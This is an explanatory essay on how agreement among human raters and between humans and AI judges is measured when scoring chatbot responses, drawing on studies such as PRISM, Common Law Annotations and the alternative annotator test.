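Detailed instructions can make raters agree with each other but not with anyone outside the study. Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023), in *Common Law Annotations*, tested this by acting as six separate research groups of two. Each pair received the same one-sentence definitions of a chatbot reply's appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness, then wrote its own guidelines for scoring replies from 1 to 5.

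Two of the six pairs of raters scored 50 replies independently, discussed their disagreements for up to half an hour, and scored the same replies again in a new order. They repeated this until their average weighted kappa passed 0.7, then started on 50 new replies. Agreement fell at first, but both pairs soon passed 0.7 again. The other four pairs discussed each set only once before moving to new replies, and none reached 0.7.

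Raters in the two successful pairs agreed more with their partners than with the other pair. For information content, one pair had decided to score how specific a reply was, while the other considered its length and whether it was factually correct. The remaining pairs also disagreed about short, generic replies. Two gave such a reply at least a 3 if it was relevant to the conversation, while two gave it a low score because it added nothing new. Unclear instructions are a convincing explanation here because Lee and colleagues could use the recorded discussions to trace the different scores to different rules.

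Amazon Mechanical Turk workers then scored replies under each set of guidelines. The averages below cover those who used the guidelines of the last four pairs.

| Quality | Kappa with the same guidelines | Kappa with different guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Information content | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Humanlikeness | 0.37 | 0.22 |

The guidelines made little difference for appropriateness, since all the pairs interpreted it as whether the reply made sense in context. They mattered more for the other two qualities. Some of the results behind these averages were irregular. For appropriateness, workers using two different sets of guidelines agreed more with each other (kappa 0.57) than workers using either set agreed among themselves.

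All the workers had passed a pilot by reaching an average kappa above 0.7 with the researchers. But when they scored the larger set, their agreement with each other ranged from 0.09 to 0.58 across the six groups and three qualities. Some of them may have passed the short pilot partly by luck.

Lee and colleagues also cite a result from SummEval, where crowd workers and experts each agreed reasonably well within their own group, but the two groups' ratings were uncorrelated. Reporting only the crowd's agreement would not have revealed this. Researchers can reduce the risk of being misled by agreement among raters if they publish their full guidelines and have a second team write its own guidelines for part of the sample. If the mean rating changes from 4.1 to 3.5 under the second guidelines, readers should know that before they compare the mean with one from another paper.

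### Error or a divided public

Some researchers treat disagreement as error. They assume that every response has a true score and that raters miss it in different directions, so averaging the ratings gets closer to that score. Other researchers treat disagreement as information about people who want different things. If five raters give a response a 5 and five give it a 1, the mean is 3, the same as if all ten had given it a 3. A developer would want to know that the first response works very well for half its readers and badly for the rest.

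Raters may disagree about intent alignment because some of them misjudge the response or because users want different things from it. A user who typed a particular prompt usually had one intention, so if outsiders disagree about whether the response met it, at least some of them are wrong. But when a company sends the same response to thousands of people, their intentions vary. Some people who ask for career advice want reassurance, and others want a list of job openings. The average of their ratings may describe few of them.

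Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, collected ratings with this second view in mind. They recruited 1,500 Prolific workers, born in 75 countries, including samples meant to represent the UK and US populations. Participants wrote their own prompts in six conversations: two on any topic, two about their values, and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four of 21 language models responded to each opening prompt, in 50 words or fewer. Participants rated the responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing it.

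The researchers deliberately gave participants no guidelines on what made a response good. This avoided imposing the researchers' own rules, but each participant had to decide whether a refusal to take sides on abortion was a fault or a strength.

Model rankings changed with the participants and the topics. Google's PaLM 2 placed four ranks lower among participants in the United States than overall. A small Llama model placed seven ranks lower in Asia, and a Mistral model seven ranks higher in Africa. Differences remained even when people asked the same thing. In one group of nearly identical prompts, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists. In the US sample, no model had more than a 45 percent chance of being a participant's favorite among four.

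These results are consistent with a divided public, but noise could produce some of them. Random samples of 100 participants also gave noticeably different rankings, so a model can move several places in a regional subgroup by chance. The 45 percent figure could also arise among people with identical tastes, because no model will win most of the time if several are about equally good and ratings are noisy. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the slider adds noise to each person's ratings and that one person's 70 may not mean the same as another's.

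### Asking the same person again

Having raters score the same responses twice can separate lasting differences between raters from noise, which a single round of ratings can't do. Suppose scores from two different raters for the same responses correlate at 0.30, while one rater's scores on two occasions correlate at 0.75. In a simple model where each occasion adds independent noise, 30 percent of the variance comes from differences between responses that all raters recognize, 45 percent from raters' lasting differences in generosity and taste, and 25 percent from noise that changes between occasions.

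A retest has to come late enough that raters don't remember their answers. In a small retest with users' own ChatGPT histories, people chose the same side again 68 percent of the time, so a fair amount of the disagreement between raters could come from individual raters being inconsistent.

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited the original participants in the 2024 dataset back for a follow-up study, *PRISM-X*, and 530 people from 52 countries took part in September 2025. Each participant saw the description of ideal AI behavior they had written almost two years earlier, and 92.0 percent agreed that it still reflected their preferences. People may find it easy to endorse their own words, though. When given the chance, 46.8 percent edited the text, but most of the edits were small.

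Participants were less consistent when they judged particular conversations. They talked with four models at once, then rated each conversation from 0 to 100 and separately ranked the four. They ranked their highest-rated conversation first in 68.8 percent of trials, compared with 25 percent by chance. Kendall's tau between the two orders was 0.57, so about 79 percent of pairs were in the same order if there were no ties. Participants gave the ratings and rankings in the same sitting, so the results don't measure stability over time. Switching from rating to ranking probably lowered the agreement, while fresh memory of the conversations probably raised it.

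The experiment also tested how much individual taste matters. The researchers trained one model on the pooled ratings of all the original participants and another that also learned from each participant's own ratings. Participants rated the pooled model 4.33 points higher than the untrained version and the personalized model 5.78 points higher, so about three quarters of the improvement came without adjusting to individuals.

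This suggests that people share more preferences than their disagreements imply, but the estimate depends on the training method. The researchers used a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and the original dataset contained only about 46 ratings per person. A better method or more data might have revealed more individual tastes. Both trained models also wrote longer responses, which participants tended to prefer, so part of the shared improvement may be due to length.

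### AI judges that agree with people more than people do

Many studies now use an AI judge to score responses, and justify this by showing that the judge agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. In *Clarify User Expertise*, agreement (AC2) between human participants ranged from 0.52 to 0.87 for accuracy, comprehensibility and satisfaction. Agreement between the AI judge and the combined human scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.85. The judge had an advantage in this comparison because combining the human scores removed some of their noise.

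In the hotel and restaurant study, AI judges matched individual workers 59.0 percent of the time, while two workers matched only 47.4 percent of the time. Without ties, the figures were 76.3 and 65.1 percent. This doesn't require the AI to be better than a careful person. Suppose each worker independently picks the system that most people would prefer with probability *a*. Two workers then agree with probability

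*a*² + (1 − *a*)²

If this equals 65.1 percent, *a* is about 77.5 percent. A judge that always picked the more popular system would agree with each worker 77.5 percent of the time, close to what Shoaeinaeini and colleagues observed. The AI judges may therefore predict the majority's choice well. But workers and AI judges will also agree if they share a bias, such as a tendency to favor longer responses. The workers weren't the users either, so none of these figures shows whether real users would have been satisfied.

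Elangovan and colleagues showed in 2024 how an overall agreement figure can make an AI judge look better than it is. In one test, the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and each item had labels from five people. Alpha was 0.70 among the people and 0.72 between the majority human label and the majority label from Claude 3 Sonnet, now an old model. The researchers then grouped the items by how much the people agreed.

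| Items | Alpha among people | Alpha between the AI and the human majority |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed (58 percent of items) | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Fewer than four agreed (16 percent) | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The AI judge seemed to do better than people on items where people disagreed with each other, and worse on items where they were unanimous. A simulated judge that answered at random showed the same pattern. When two people disagree, a third answer matches one of them or neither, so even a random judge can't agree with them less than they agreed with each other.

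Part of the contrast arises because the table groups together the items on which all five people agreed, which guarantees an alpha of 1.00 for that group. A sixth person would probably have disagreed on some of those items, so the gap between 1.00 and 0.83 exaggerates how much worse the AI did than a new human rater would have. The unanimous items are still the best place to look for the AI's mistakes, because human error is less likely to explain a disagreement there.

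The choice of measure can also change how good a judge looks. For the relevance of summaries in SummEval, scores from an AI judge called G-Eval had an alpha of 0.25 with the human median, which suggests rejecting the judge, but a rank correlation of 0.53, which suggests moderate success. A correlation can hide some errors. For example, another judge, Mistral Large 2, almost never gave a 5 for coherence, although more than 24 percent of the summaries had a human median of 5.

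### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues designed a test that compares an AI judge with individual raters and ends in a yes or no. For ratings on a numerical scale, it works as follows:

1. Leave out one rater. For each response, measure how far that rater's score is from the remaining raters' scores, and how far the AI's score is from them.
2. Calculate the share of responses on which the AI is at least as close as the rater, and the share on which the rater is at least as close as the AI. Ties count toward both.
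3. Test whether the AI's share is significantly larger than the rater's share minus a margin, which allows for the lower cost of AI. The suggested margin is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts.
4. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The AI passes if it beats at least half of them.

The distance in the first step is the square root of the average squared difference between scores. In the invented table, raters A, B and C gave response 5 scores of 1, 3 and 2. Suppose an AI judge gives it a 2. With rater A left out, A's distance from B and C is √((2² + 1²)/2) = 1.58, and the AI's is √((1² + 0²)/2) = 0.71, so the AI is closer.

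Suppose that over 100 responses the AI is closer than a crowd worker on 30, further away on 20 and tied on 50. The AI is then closer or tied on 80 percent of responses, and the worker on 70 percent. With the 0.1 margin, the AI wins (*p* = 0.003). Without it, the result would not be significant (*p* = 0.08). The margin can even let a slightly worse judge pass. An AI that was closer than an expert on 20 responses, further away on 25 and tied on 55 would still win with the 0.2 margin (*p* = 0.01).

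The test needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 responses. Calderon and colleagues tried six models, all now outdated, on ten datasets. No model passed on MT-Bench or SummEval when given only instructions, but two passed on SummEval after seeing four scored examples. On a dataset about the quality of prompts, GPT-4o mini beat 12 of 13 raters.

If the remaining raters disagree with each other, luck largely determines whether the AI or the excluded rater comes closer to them. The test then has little power, and even a good AI judge is likely to fail. The cause might be unclear guidelines, unsuitable raters or a subjective task, and a better AI wouldn't solve any of these problems.

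### Testing AI judges with a changing crowd

The original test also needs the same raters to score the same responses, which crowd studies seldom arrange. Omar and colleagues found that 11 of their 20 datasets didn't meet this requirement, so they developed AltRA-Test. It draws three human ratings per response, calculates alpha, then replaces one of the three with the AI's rating and recalculates alpha, repeating this on many resampled sets of responses. The AI passes if a statistical test at the 5 percent level rules out an increase in disagreement (1 minus alpha) of 10 percent or more. For example, if alpha is 0.60 among the humans, it must stay above 0.56 with the AI's ratings included, and if it is 0.20, it must stay above 0.12.

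The 18 models in the 2026 test included Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset when they reasoned step by step before answering, and in 95 with the best prompting method for each combination. Every model passed on a dataset about sentiment in restaurant reviews, but none passed on one about loneliness, where human alpha was 0.90 and fell to 0.61 or less when an AI rating replaced one of the three human ratings.

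One dataset, in which people identified objects in small images, also had known correct answers. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works for questions with a correct answer, but ratings of intent alignment rarely come with one.

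AltRA-Test has the opposite weakness to the earlier test. When people hardly agree, a judge that answers at random can pass, because the test's margin grows with human disagreement. In simulations this happened only when human alpha was below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Many datasets of preferences between AI outputs fall below that level, so researchers would first have to improve the instructions or choose responses that differ more.

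Passing the test also means agreeing with whatever views most raters share. In another simulation, raters belonged to a larger and a smaller group with different views, and an AI judge that followed the larger group usually passed. Researchers who care about both groups can run the test separately in each if they have at least three ratings per response from each group. If most raters misread the user, an AI judge that misreads the prompt in the same way can also pass.

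An AI judge's ratings can also correlate closely with people's but be higher or lower on average. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), an AI judge's scores correlated with the human consensus about as well as people's scores correlated with each other. But the judge gave responses from OpenAI's GPT models an average of 3.85, while people gave them 3.52. It gave responses from Anthropic's Claude models 3.56, while people gave them 3.40. The GPT models therefore led by 0.29 points in the AI's ratings and 0.12 points in people's.

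AI systems that imitate particular users have a harder task. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's profile and the four conversations that the participant had ranked. Its first choice matched the participant's in 40.1 percent of trials, whereas people's own ratings and rankings matched 68.8 percent of the time. It ranked the first conversation it read as best 33.8 percent of the time and the last one only 15.0 percent, although the order was random. Averaged over all participants, its scores for the four models still correlated at 0.99 with the human results, but it reversed the top two, which people had rated almost equally.
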